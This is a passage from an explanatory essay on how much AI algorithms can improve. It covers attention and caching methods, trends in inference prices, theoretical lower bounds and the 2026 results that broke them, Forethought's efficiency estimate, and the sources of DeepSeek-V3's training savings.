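Even a compressed cache takes time to read if the model reads all of it for every new token. Sparse attention reads the entries for only some of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) introduces a version in which a small network, called an indexer, quickly scores each earlier token for relevance, and attention then reads only the entries with the highest scores.

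For a text of L tokens, the main attention makes roughly L × k comparisons instead of L², where k is the number of entries each token reads. The indexer still compares every pair, as *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) points out, but each comparison takes much less computation because it uses shorter lists of numbers. Total computation therefore still grows with the square of the length, but with a much smaller constant factor.

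Developers can add sparse attention to a finished model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that DeepSeek did this by training an existing model on another 943.7 billion tokens, while the GLM-5 team needed only 20 billion for its main adaptation stage. The paper also reports that the change reduced attention computation on long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2, with results close to those of the original model. Sparse attention can still miss a relevant token, so similar average scores do not guarantee the same answer to every question.

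Later models save much more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 on a text of a million tokens, and 10% as much cache. In the upper half of V4.1-Flash's layers, the first indexer still scans the whole text, but it also picks 16,384 candidate positions. Later indexers search only these candidates, and each selects 512. As the text grows from 4,000 to a million tokens, the computation per output token rises by only a quarter.

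Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a table of fixed size. A version that Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues described in 2020 multiplies each token's key by its value and adds the result to the table. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, the table has 128 × 128, or 16,384, entries, as many as an ordinary attention head stores for 64 tokens. For a text of 8,500 tokens, the table is 133 times smaller than the ordinary cache.

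Linear attention stores the text in a table of fixed size, so the computation per token does not depend on the text's length, but the table can mix together details that an ordinary cache keeps separate. Many developers therefore combine linear layers with some full-attention layers, which still need a cache that grows with the text.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

At 16 bits per parameter, Kimi K2.6 would take up 2,000 gigabytes instead of 500. Storing the parameters in 4 bits therefore cuts the memory traffic they cause to a quarter, even on chips that cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek-V4, for example, stores most of its expert parameters in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers. On current hardware, this is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the gain comes from storing and moving less data.

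Rounding changes the output, so DeepSeek simulates it during training to help the model adapt. V4.1-Flash stores most of its cache in 4-bit numbers, with an 8-bit scale for each group of 16, for an average of 4.5 bits per number. DeepSeek found that this reduced performance only slightly. The cache for the most recent tokens was more sensitive to rounding, so the company kept it at 8 bits.

| Method | Main saving | Size of the saving | Same output? |
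|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | Memory traffic in prefill and training | Up to 3 times faster training of GPT-2 | Yes, apart from rounding |
| Speculative decoding | Steps of the large model | About 3 times in decoding, 1.6 to 2 times overall | Same probabilities |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | 31 times for Kimi K2.6, against a dense model of equal size | No |
| Latent attention | Cache | 32 times in the example above | No |
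| Sparse attention | Arithmetic and cache reads on long texts | 1.5 to 2 times less attention computation in GLM-5 | No |
| Linear attention | Cache | 133 times at 8,500 tokens in the example above | No |
| Fewer bits | Memory size and traffic | 4 times from 16 bits to 4 | No |

### Why the savings do not simply multiply

Multiplying the factors in the table would greatly overstate the total gain, partly because each method affects only part of the traffic. With 200 users and 8,500 tokens each, shrinking Kimi K2.6's cache to a quarter of its size reduces total traffic from 556 to 514 gigabytes per step, so decoding speeds up by only 8%. With 800 users and 128,500 tokens each, the same change makes decoding 2.9 times as fast.

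Most requests are much shorter than a million tokens. In data that Epoch AI cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the average request had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. Coding agents averaged around 25,000 input tokens. DeepSeek's savings at a million tokens therefore matter a lot for some agents but very little for a short question.

A second reason is that arithmetic limits throughput once memory traffic is low enough. Chips can process one user's prompt while fetching data for another user's answer, so the total time is roughly the arithmetic time or the memory time, whichever is longer. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, Epoch AI's figures imply 1.3 to 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic. The memory traffic takes 4.8 milliseconds per user when 200 people share the rack, and 1.6 milliseconds when 800 do. Removing all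 the memory traffic would raise throughput more than threefold with 200 users, but by only 5–20% with 800.

Several methods also use the same idle arithmetic units. Serving more users gives these units more tokens to process, speculative decoding has them check draft tokens, and latent attention adds computation to make the cache smaller. Once an operator has used up the spare capacity with one method, the others help less. Epoch AI notes, for example, that with speculative decoding, adding users stops helping at a smaller number of users.

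Some methods work well together. For example, a smaller cache leaves memory for more users, so each read of the parameters can serve more of them. But the gain from a new method depends on what the system already does, so one that gives a tenfold improvement over a simple program may give a far smaller one in a well-run service.

### How fast prices have fallen

Prices reflect the combined effect of these methods and many other factors. Epoch AI recorded the price per token of models that matched earlier milestones on six benchmarks, and fitted a trend to the cheapest ones. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all milestones, the annual factor ranged from 9 to 900.

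The fastest price declines come from very short periods. In Epoch AI's trend, the price of reaching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond fell from $11.09 to $0.21 per million tokens between May and December 2024. That is a 53-fold drop in seven months, equivalent to almost 900-fold over a year, but it is based on only four models. Epoch AI later wrote in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the study was not ideal evidence because it ignored the length of answers and was unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks.

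Gundlach and colleagues addressed the first problem by calculating the cost of running a whole test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for them, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost of the test) = a + b × score + c × time

after converting the scores to a scale without an upper limit. The value of c shows how fast the cost changes when the score stays the same. Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

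Several things besides algorithms could lower these costs. Sellers may accept smaller profit margins, so the team made a separate estimate for open-weight models. Any company can offer these models, so their prices should be close to what they cost to run. The team also divided by about 1.43 for each year to remove the effect of falling hardware prices. The table gives the yearly factor by which costs fell, with 90% confidence intervals.

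| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| Competition mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

At 3.2 times a year, a tenfold gain takes two years, with a confidence interval from just over one year to more than five. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate for hardware, a 1.49-fold gain a year, would lower the rate only to 3.1. The choice of models matters far more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not only those that were best for their price, the adjusted factor for GPQA Diamond dropped to 0.85, meaning that costs rose slightly. The team suggests that the developers of the other models were aiming for goals such as speed or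 skills outside the test. The threefold rate therefore describes the models that are best for their price, which a buyer with a single fixed task would care about, rather than the average model.

The remaining factor of three also includes more than the methods in this section. A developer can cut the cost of inference without changing the inference software by training a small model for longer, or using distillation, until it matches an older, bigger one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its base model roughly matches V4-Pro, released earlier the same year, with about a third as many parameters, and attributes this partly to better training data.

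Some of that saving comes from using more computation in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that a tenfold cut in inference computation takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. This trade can be very worthwhile for a company with millions of users, but it doesn't require a better algorithm.

Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* reports a 64-fold fall per year, based on the cost per task on two coding benchmarks. In its clearest example, the cost of matching GPT-4 on one of them fell from about $0.60 to $0.0014. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of energy use that found only a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware, or about 1.8-fold a year if the period was two years. Threefold a year is a reasonable middle estimate, since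 it covers whole tasks and removes the two most obvious confounders. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes just over two years, compared with about six years for chip performance per dollar.

### Reasoning models and longer answers

Reasoning models, by contrast, make inference more expensive, because they write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a better result takes a hundred times as many, that result costs ten times as much.

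Higher spending also accounts for some of the apparent progress. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast when Gundlach's team held the cost of running the test constant. The difference was much smaller on competition mathematics and programming. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may have raised scores more on those tests without directly making answers more expensive.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps models make use of longer answers, which makes its benefits a lasting expense. Training costs can be spread over all users, but each long chain of reasoning has to be paid for separately. In reply, Epoch AI accepts much of this for new abilities but doubts that the cost lasts. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December,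 GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Although its tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch AI also says the trend could slow, because very small models may never become good general agents, and models trained on the output of larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

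Both sides can be right, because they describe different buyers. A company that automates the same task every year benefits from each fall in price, while one that always wants the best model may pay more each year despite better algorithms. The first buyer matters more for the Hacker News commenter's comparison, since a tenfold gain means the same result for a tenth of the cost. On that measure, inference software has improved much faster than silicon, through smaller models and many overlapping savings rather than a single invention.

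## Whether algorithms have a fundamental limit

The Hacker News commenter wrote that no physical limit prevents the discovery of much better algorithms. A reader can easily take that to mean any of three things:

- No law of physics forbids much better algorithms.
- No mathematical theorem forbids them.
- Much better algorithms exist, and people can find them.

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit (Landauer's bound) but no minimum number of operations for a task. The claim that physics sets no limit on algorithms is therefore true, but it is of almost no use to an investor. The claim that no theorem sets a limit is false for many problems. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, and mathematicians have since proved minimum numbers of steps for many problems that computers can solve. Only the claim that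 better algorithms exist bears on the demand for chips. No theorem settles that claim for language models, so the evidence has to be indirect.

### What a lower bound rules out

A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm of a given kind can solve a problem in fewer than a certain number of steps. Sorting is the standard example. Suppose a program may compare two items at a time and use no other information about them. Three items can stand in six different orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can tell apart only four orders, and some lists need a third. In general, n items have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ of them. The number of comparisons therefore has to be at least

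log₂(n!) ≈ n log₂ n − 1.44n

Any sorting method based on comparisons needs an average of at least 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million items. Quicksort averages about 25 million. Switching from bubble sort to quicksort therefore cut the number of comparisons 20,000-fold, but no later comparison method can improve on quicksort's average by more than a factor of 1.34. If a new algorithm brings language models a similarly large gain, there could be just as little room for improvement afterward.

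The bound applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. A program can instead sort a million six-digit numbers by dropping each into one of ten piles according to its last digit, stacking the piles in order, and repeating this for the other five digits. That takes six million placements and no comparisons.

OpenAI claims to have proved a limit for matrix multiplication too, which is the main work of a language model. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two matrices of width n. In 1969 Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and multiplied them with seven block multiplications instead of eight. Repeating this inside each block reduces the total to about n^2.81. Later work lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible, since any method has to write down n² results. In November 2026 OpenAI announced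 a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. According to the proof, a faster method would make it possible to compress certain networks, which test whether the entries in a list are all different, below their proven minimum size.

OpenAI's paper also gives a minimum for each size: at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices 8,192 numbers wide, that is 320 million, while the ordinary method uses 550 billion. The theorem therefore does not rule out a 1,700-fold reduction at this size, although Maier expects no change in practical computing. The minimum also applies only to multiplying two arbitrary matrices. A developer who builds a mixture of experts avoids most of the matrix multiplications, and the theorem does not limit how many a good language model needs.

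Bounds that cover every possible algorithm are much harder to prove. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) considers circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can imitate any program. Nobody has proved that any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly needs a circuit that grows faster than in proportion to its input. Mathematicians usually cannot prove that a faster algorithm is impossible even where they suspect it is, so the lack of such a proof is poor evidence that a faster algorithm exists.

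### Attention and the hypothesis behind its limits

Researchers often settle for a conditional lower bound, which assumes that some unproved hypothesis is true. The best-known limits on attention are of this kind. The computation needed for exact attention grows with the square of the text's length. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that a program can closely approximate the result in nearly linear time if the numbers representing the tokens are small enough. They also proved that once those numbers reach roughly the square root of the logarithm of the text's length, no method can achieve high accuracy in time proportional to the length raised to a power below 2, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false.

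SETH concerns logical formulas made of conditions such as "A is true or B is false". A program can always search for values of n variables that satisfy every condition by trying all 2ⁿ combinations. According to SETH, no method does fundamentally better on all such formulas, because for any number c below 2, such as 1.99, some formulas with long enough conditions take more than cⁿ steps.

The link to attention relies on another problem, called orthogonal vectors. A program is given two lists, each containing n vectors of 0s and 1s, and must determine whether there is a pair of vectors, one from each list, that never have a 1 in the same position. Checking all pairs takes about n² comparisons.

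1. To turn a formula into this problem, split its variables into two halves and list all 2^(n/2) settings of each half. Represent every setting by a vector with a 1 for each condition that it fails to satisfy. A pair with no shared 1 satisfies the whole formula. An algorithm that handled N vectors in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve the formula in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH.
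2. To turn orthogonal vectors into attention, encode the vectors as tokens so that an orthogonal pair gets an unusually high score. Attention raises e to the power of each score, so with large enough numbers the high scores dominate, and an accurate output reveals whether such a pair exists.

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH. For conditions of any fixed length, their algorithms need only 2^(o(n)) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. The limit on attention may still hold, because the argument in step 1 runs in only one direction. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would solve formulas quickly, but a fast algorithm for formulas is not known to help with orthogonal vectors. Chukhin lists the orthogonal vectors conjecture as open, and *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (2026) points out that the bounds on attention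 follow directly from it, without SETH.

The bounds have nevertheless lost some of their support. SETH had been a major reason to believe that orthogonal vectors is hard, and the main evidence now is that earlier attempts to solve it faster have failed. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) shows that a different hypothesis about formulas would serve the same purpose as SETH, but that hypothesis is also unproved. Chukhin proved, without relying on any hypothesis, that exhaustive search is nearly the best method for orthogonal vectors within one narrow class of circuits, those with a fixed number of layers.

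Even if the conjecture is true, the limit would do little to prevent a tenfold gain. It concerns the exponent, and a method that needs a tenth of n² steps still has an exponent of 2. DeepSeek's sparse attention saves computation this way. The limit also concerns very accurate answers on the hardest possible inputs, which may not resemble real text. *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) notes that Alman and Song left open whether a coarser approximation could be fast in more cases, and aims to close that gap.

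A developer can also avoid the quadratic growth in computation by training a model with linear attention. That model computes something different, and the theorem doesn't establish whether its answers are worse. Attention is also often a small part of the total computation. In a model that represents each token with 8,000 numbers, eliminating the comparisons between tokens would save only about 9% of the computation for a text of 6,000 tokens.

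### The floor under the loss

Training has no comparable lower bound on computation, but mathematics does limit the result. A model's average loss is the sum of two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities

The entropy measures how unpredictable the text is to someone who knows the true probability of every next token. Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. The best possible model gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.693. A model that always gives heads a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.916, so its penalty is 0.223. The penalty can fall to zero, but no algorithm or computer can bring the loss below the entropy.

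Human writing has some entropy too, because a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated its size in their 2022 study by fitting the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term is what remains when the model and its training set are infinitely large. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, comes out at 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 after rounding. On this text, unlimited resources would therefore lower its loss by only 13%.

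The figure of 1.69 is an extrapolation, not a measured entropy. It covers both true randomness and any pattern that transformers trained this way would never learn, so a better method might get below it.

We can know the lowest possible loss on a text without knowing how much computation it takes to get close to it. The digits of π look random, and a model that had found no pattern in them would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30. But their entropy is zero for anyone who knows the rule, because a short program can calculate each digit with little computation. Well-encrypted text can also have low entropy for someone with the key, but there is no known way to predict it without the key in a reasonable time.

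For language models, the obvious lower bounds on training computation are extremely weak. An algorithm that learned from all of Chinchilla's training text would need at least one operation per token, or 1.4 × 10¹² operations. Chinchilla's training run took 5.9 × 10²³, over 400 billion times as many. Nobody expects an algorithm to come near one operation per token, but no theorem shows where the minimum lies between these numbers.

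### Barriers that fell in 2026

Several limits on algorithms that experts had trusted for decades were disproved within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, scans the list from both ends for two others that cancel it, which takes about n² steps. Another concerned all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two of n places, for which the standard method takes about n³ steps. Most experts had believed that no algorithm could lower either exponent.

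Their reasons were mainly historical. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note written two years earlier but never posted. The first reason it gives for believing the 3SUM conjecture is that many people had tried and failed to find a faster method, which the author admits is not mathematical evidence. A fast 3SUM algorithm still seemed less far-fetched than one that would disprove the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because it would yield fast solutions to only 15 to 20 equivalent problems, by the author's count, rather than to a vast class.

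*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in n^2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the central algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. Earlier work had reduced both problems to computing certain entries of the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. Older fast methods calculate every entry. The new algorithm adapts a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, based on an identity from 1981, by leaving out the operations that affect only unwanted entries.

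Mathematicians had also proved that certain kinds of algorithm for these problems could never do better than n² or n³, but the new algorithms are of a different kind, just as sorting into piles differs from sorting by comparison. The same thing happened with hypercliques. In the simplest version of that problem, a program searches a list of triples for four items of which every three form a triple on the list. Two proofs had shown that broad families of algebraic methods need n⁴ steps. Each method in the more powerful family combines the data in one fixed order. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) presents an algorithm, found almost entirely by AI, that avoids both limits by using one order for some parts of the calculation and another for the rest.

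Perhaps the most surprising result was a faster way to multiply whole numbers. The best previous method took about n log n steps to multiply two n-digit numbers, and most experts thought this was optimal. OpenAI's October algorithm divides that number of steps by a tiny power of log n. Harvey (2026) remarked in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* that most of the other astonishing results in the same release "were at least supposed to be true".

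The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, had also needed about n log n operations since 1965. In November OpenAI lowered this to about n√(log n) and proved that no smaller power of the logarithm is possible for linear circuits, in which each step multiplies two existing values by constants and adds the results. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that a 1973 proof had put the minimum at n log n, but only for circuits whose constants are no larger than one. The minimum is lower without that restriction.

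The table shows what these results would save if every step cost the same in the old and new methods.

| Problem | Old steps | New steps | Saving at a large but realistic size | Size needed for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | 1.6% for a billion numbers | 10^1,250 numbers |
| Shortest paths | n³ | n^2.9995 | 0.7% for a million places | 10^2,000 places |
| Hypercliques of four items | n⁴ | n^3.99999 | 0.01% for a million items | 10^100,000 items |
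| Fourier transform | n log n | n√(log n) | 78% for a million samples | 10^30 samples |
| Logical formulas (OpenAI's method) | 2ⁿ | 2^(o(n)) | none | over 10^39,000 variables and clauses |

For 3SUM, the ratio of old steps to new is n^0.0008. At a billion numbers this is 10^(9 × 0.0008), or 1.017, so the new method saves 1.6% of the steps. A more complicated algorithm usually takes longer per step, which would wipe out a gain of that size. The last row comes from Szeider. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that OpenAI's algorithm for formulas starts to do anything cleverer than trying every possibility only at 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even the Fourier transform's apparent saving of 78% leaves out the movement of data, which takes most of the time in real programs.

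These results give the commenter some reason for hope. Better algorithms existed despite decades of failure to find them, and the main ingredients of the 3SUM algorithm had been in print for more than 40 years. First versions also tend to be improved. Chukhin cites several faster 3SUM algorithms from the following weeks, and the exponent for matrix multiplication fell from Strassen's 2.81 to 2.25 over 57 years. But 3SUM is still far from a useful result, since a tenfold saving on a billion numbers would require an exponent of 1.89.

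*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of the bounds that depended on one of the refuted hypotheses still hold under a weaker one from 1990, with slightly smaller exponents. For matrix multiplication, experts were too optimistic, hoping for an exponent of 2 that the new theorem rules out. Expert opinion about undiscovered algorithms has thus been unreliable in both directions.

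The progress that has made AI cheaper is of a different kind. Theorists try to lower exponents and ignore constant factors, while a developer who halves the cost of training has usually changed only a constant. A tenfold gain in AI does not require overturning a famous hypothesis, so the events of 2026 are at best weak evidence that such a gain is near.

### Forethought's trillionfold estimate

A more direct attempt to measure the remaining room compares AI with the human brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold. Forethought, a research organisation, describes the essay as a rough note in which it has limited confidence. The estimate has three steps:

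1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. This corresponds to a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for about 30 years.
2. If the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 repeated itself, GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. If each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person's, which leaves five orders of magnitude.
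3. The brain itself is not the best possible learner. Better data and better learning algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders, for a total of 9 to 15. The midpoint is 12.

The first step depends on how to count a brain's operations. Any figure in FLOP is a judgment about how much computation a program would need to do the same work, because neurons do not multiply numbers. A figure of 10¹⁷ operations per second would reduce the twelve orders of magnitude to ten, and a figure of 10¹³ would increase them to fourteen.

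The second step compares the computation used in training without showing that the two learners end up equally capable. Chinchilla's training took slightly less computation than Forethought's figure for a human lifetime. By that measure it learned as efficiently as a person, yet it could not do a typical adult's job. But a language model also learns far more facts than anyone could. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day over 60 years would read about 3.7 billion tokens, and Chinchilla's training set would take 380 such lifetimes to read. If a model knows as much as hundreds of specialists, it may be fairer to compare its training with the education of more than one person, which would make the gap smaller than 100,000-fold.

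The essay also dates from March 2025, before GPT-6 existed, so its figure of 10²⁹ FLOP is a projection. If a model with the same abilities took less compute to train, there would be less room for improvement. This part of the estimate therefore depends on how inefficient a hypothetical model would be as much as on how good algorithms could become.

The third step contributes up to two thirds of the total and has the least evidence. Forethought argues that people spend little of their lives in concentrated study, that the brain has too little experience for its size, and that evolution is a blind search that had to work within biological constraints. It adds that people differ greatly in ability, which suggests that the typical brain is far from the best possible one. These are good reasons to expect some room to improve on the brain, but they do not by themselves establish a factor of 10,000,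 let alone ten billion. Combining several improvements can also yield less than expected, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they tested changes to language models together.

A deeper objection is that evolution shaped the newborn brain's structure, drives and ways of learning over hundreds of millions of years, and the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves all of that out. If each brain in a single line of ancestors going back 500 million years was a thousandth as fast as a modern human's, together they would have performed about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 16,000 times the figure for one lifetime. Evolution also worked on enormous populations, so a full count would be far higher. If this computation counts as training, a human took more computation to produce than GPT-6 would, and the five orders of magnitude in the second step disappear.

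However, the genome can hold only a small part of what an adult knows. It contains about three billion letters of two bits each, or less than 0.8 gigabytes for the whole body, while the parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes. People inherit something closer to a model's design and training method than to its trained parameters, and they have to learn subjects such as French and chemistry. Researchers do not count the work of inventing the transformer as part of the compute used to train every model built on it. Similarly, a compact design that evolution found could in principle be written as code and reused without repeating the search.

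Whether to count evolution therefore depends on the question. The brain's lifetime figure is enough as evidence that an efficient learning method exists, provided that a program can imitate whatever makes the brain efficient. The estimate could then be wrong by ten orders of magnitude and still leave room for a hundredfold gain, much more than the tenfold gain the commenter had in mind. Evolution's whole search counts when judging how hard such a method is to find. Researchers can search far more intelligently than evolution did, but we can't estimate from the brain how long they will need, and Forethought itself warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before software reaches any physical limit.

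## What the DeepSeek episode showed

DeepSeek was the commenter's main evidence that vastly better algorithms might be possible. Investors noticed the company in January 2025, but much of the relevant work was older. DeepSeek released V2, a mixture-of-experts model, in May 2024. Costello (2025) reports in *Cost and Efficiency of DeepSeek* that V2 has 236 billion parameters, uses 21 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 8 trillion tokens of text. Costello rates it notably weaker than Meta's Llama 3 70B.

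DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, which added reasoning to V3 and performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

A week later, on Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by 16.86%. *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports that no company had ever lost as much market value in one day. The previous record, also set by Nvidia, was a loss of about $279 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. Fortune (2025) listed falls of over 19% for the chip designer Broadcom, more than 15% for TSMC's US-listed shares and nearly 8% for ASML, which supplies TSMC with machines.

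By then V3's training cost had been public for a month. R1 brought it to wide attention, and many people conflated the two models. V3 was cheap to train for its quality, while R1 showed that a short second stage of training could turn such a model into a good reasoner.

### Where V3's saving came from

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The obvious model to compare it with was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a dense transformer, which uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and a training set of 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives

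V3: 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama: 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10²⁵. The table also includes the GPU hours that Willison quoted in *DeepSeek v3* on 26 December.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama divided by V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
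| Training computation | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11.5 |
| GPU hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Operations per second per GPU | 327 trillion | 341 trillion | 1.04 |

Nearly all of the saving came from using fewer parameters per token. The rule slightly overstates V3's saving because it leaves out attention. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes attention over texts of 4,096 tokens and gives 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. After adjusting for the number of tokens, Llama's training took 10.3 times as much computation as V3's.

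The last row of the table shows that each of DeepSeek's GPUs did slightly less useful work per second than each of Meta's. This is surprising because DeepSeek did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which its chips can process at up to twice the speed of the 16-bit numbers Meta used. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that V3's training used only about 23% of the chips' rated speed, and attributes this to the difficulty of training a mixture of experts.

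The difficulty is communication between GPUs, because each token needs eight specialised experts in each of 58 layers, and most of these are on other GPUs. Each transfer to an expert contains 7,168 numbers at two bytes each, so the outgoing traffic over the whole training set comes to about 10²⁰ bytes. Epoch AI calculates that sending it would take more than 11 days if each of the 2,048 GPUs received 50 gigabytes per second. The results also have to be sent back, and the backward step needs its own transfers, so communication alone could have taken longer than the 55 days that the run lasted.

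DeepSeek's engineers hid much of this delay by having the GPUs work on some tokens while others were in transit. They also made a token's experts more likely to be close together, which moved traffic onto the faster links between neighbouring GPUs. Both techniques mattered more because DeepSeek was using the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links.

The 8-bit format and the overlapped communication thus kept the mixture of experts from losing its advantage to idle chips. They did not add a further saving, at least in comparison with Meta's run. Multiplying a factor of 11 for the design by a factor of two for the number format would therefore overstate DeepSeek's gain.

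V3 is also cheaper to run. Its compressed cache takes up about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 405B, even though Llama already saves memory by sharing keys and values among attention heads.

Using a tenth of the computation is a tenfold compute-equivalent gain only if the two models are equally good. Epoch AI judged V3 at least as good as Llama 405B, so the gain over Llama was at least tenfold. It is harder to determine how much of that gain came from algorithms, because DeepSeek published V3's parameters and described its design in detail but did not release the training data. Epoch AI suspects that DeepSeek's data was also better than Meta's.

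### What $5.6 million pays for

DeepSeek reported that training on each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took 2,664,000 GPU hours. Later stages of training brought the total to 2,788,000, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5,576,000. The company used its own cluster, so it did not actually pay this rent.

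DeepSeek's reported figures for training V3 are plausible, though some people suspected it had understated the cost. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training costs to predict 2.5 million GPU hours for V3, close to the reported figure. Its dollar estimate of $2.9 million is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing. Epoch AI also found no evidence of underreporting, and thought the reported number of hours was, if anything, high for a model of this design.

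The total covers only the final training run, not salaries, data, failed attempts or the experiments that led to the design. Amodei cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of American AI companies.

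Experiments on new algorithms can require a lot of computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, and estimated how much computation researchers used to develop each. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. Better algorithms therefore depend partly on having more chips to test them on, which the commenter leaves out when contrasting silicon with ideas.

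DeepSeek may also have benefited from other companies' training runs. *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal* reports that DeepSeek, responding to claims that it had distilled OpenAI's models, denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that its training data included text from them. If V3 learned much from this text, part of its efficiency came from OpenAI's spending, though nobody outside DeepSeek can measure how much.

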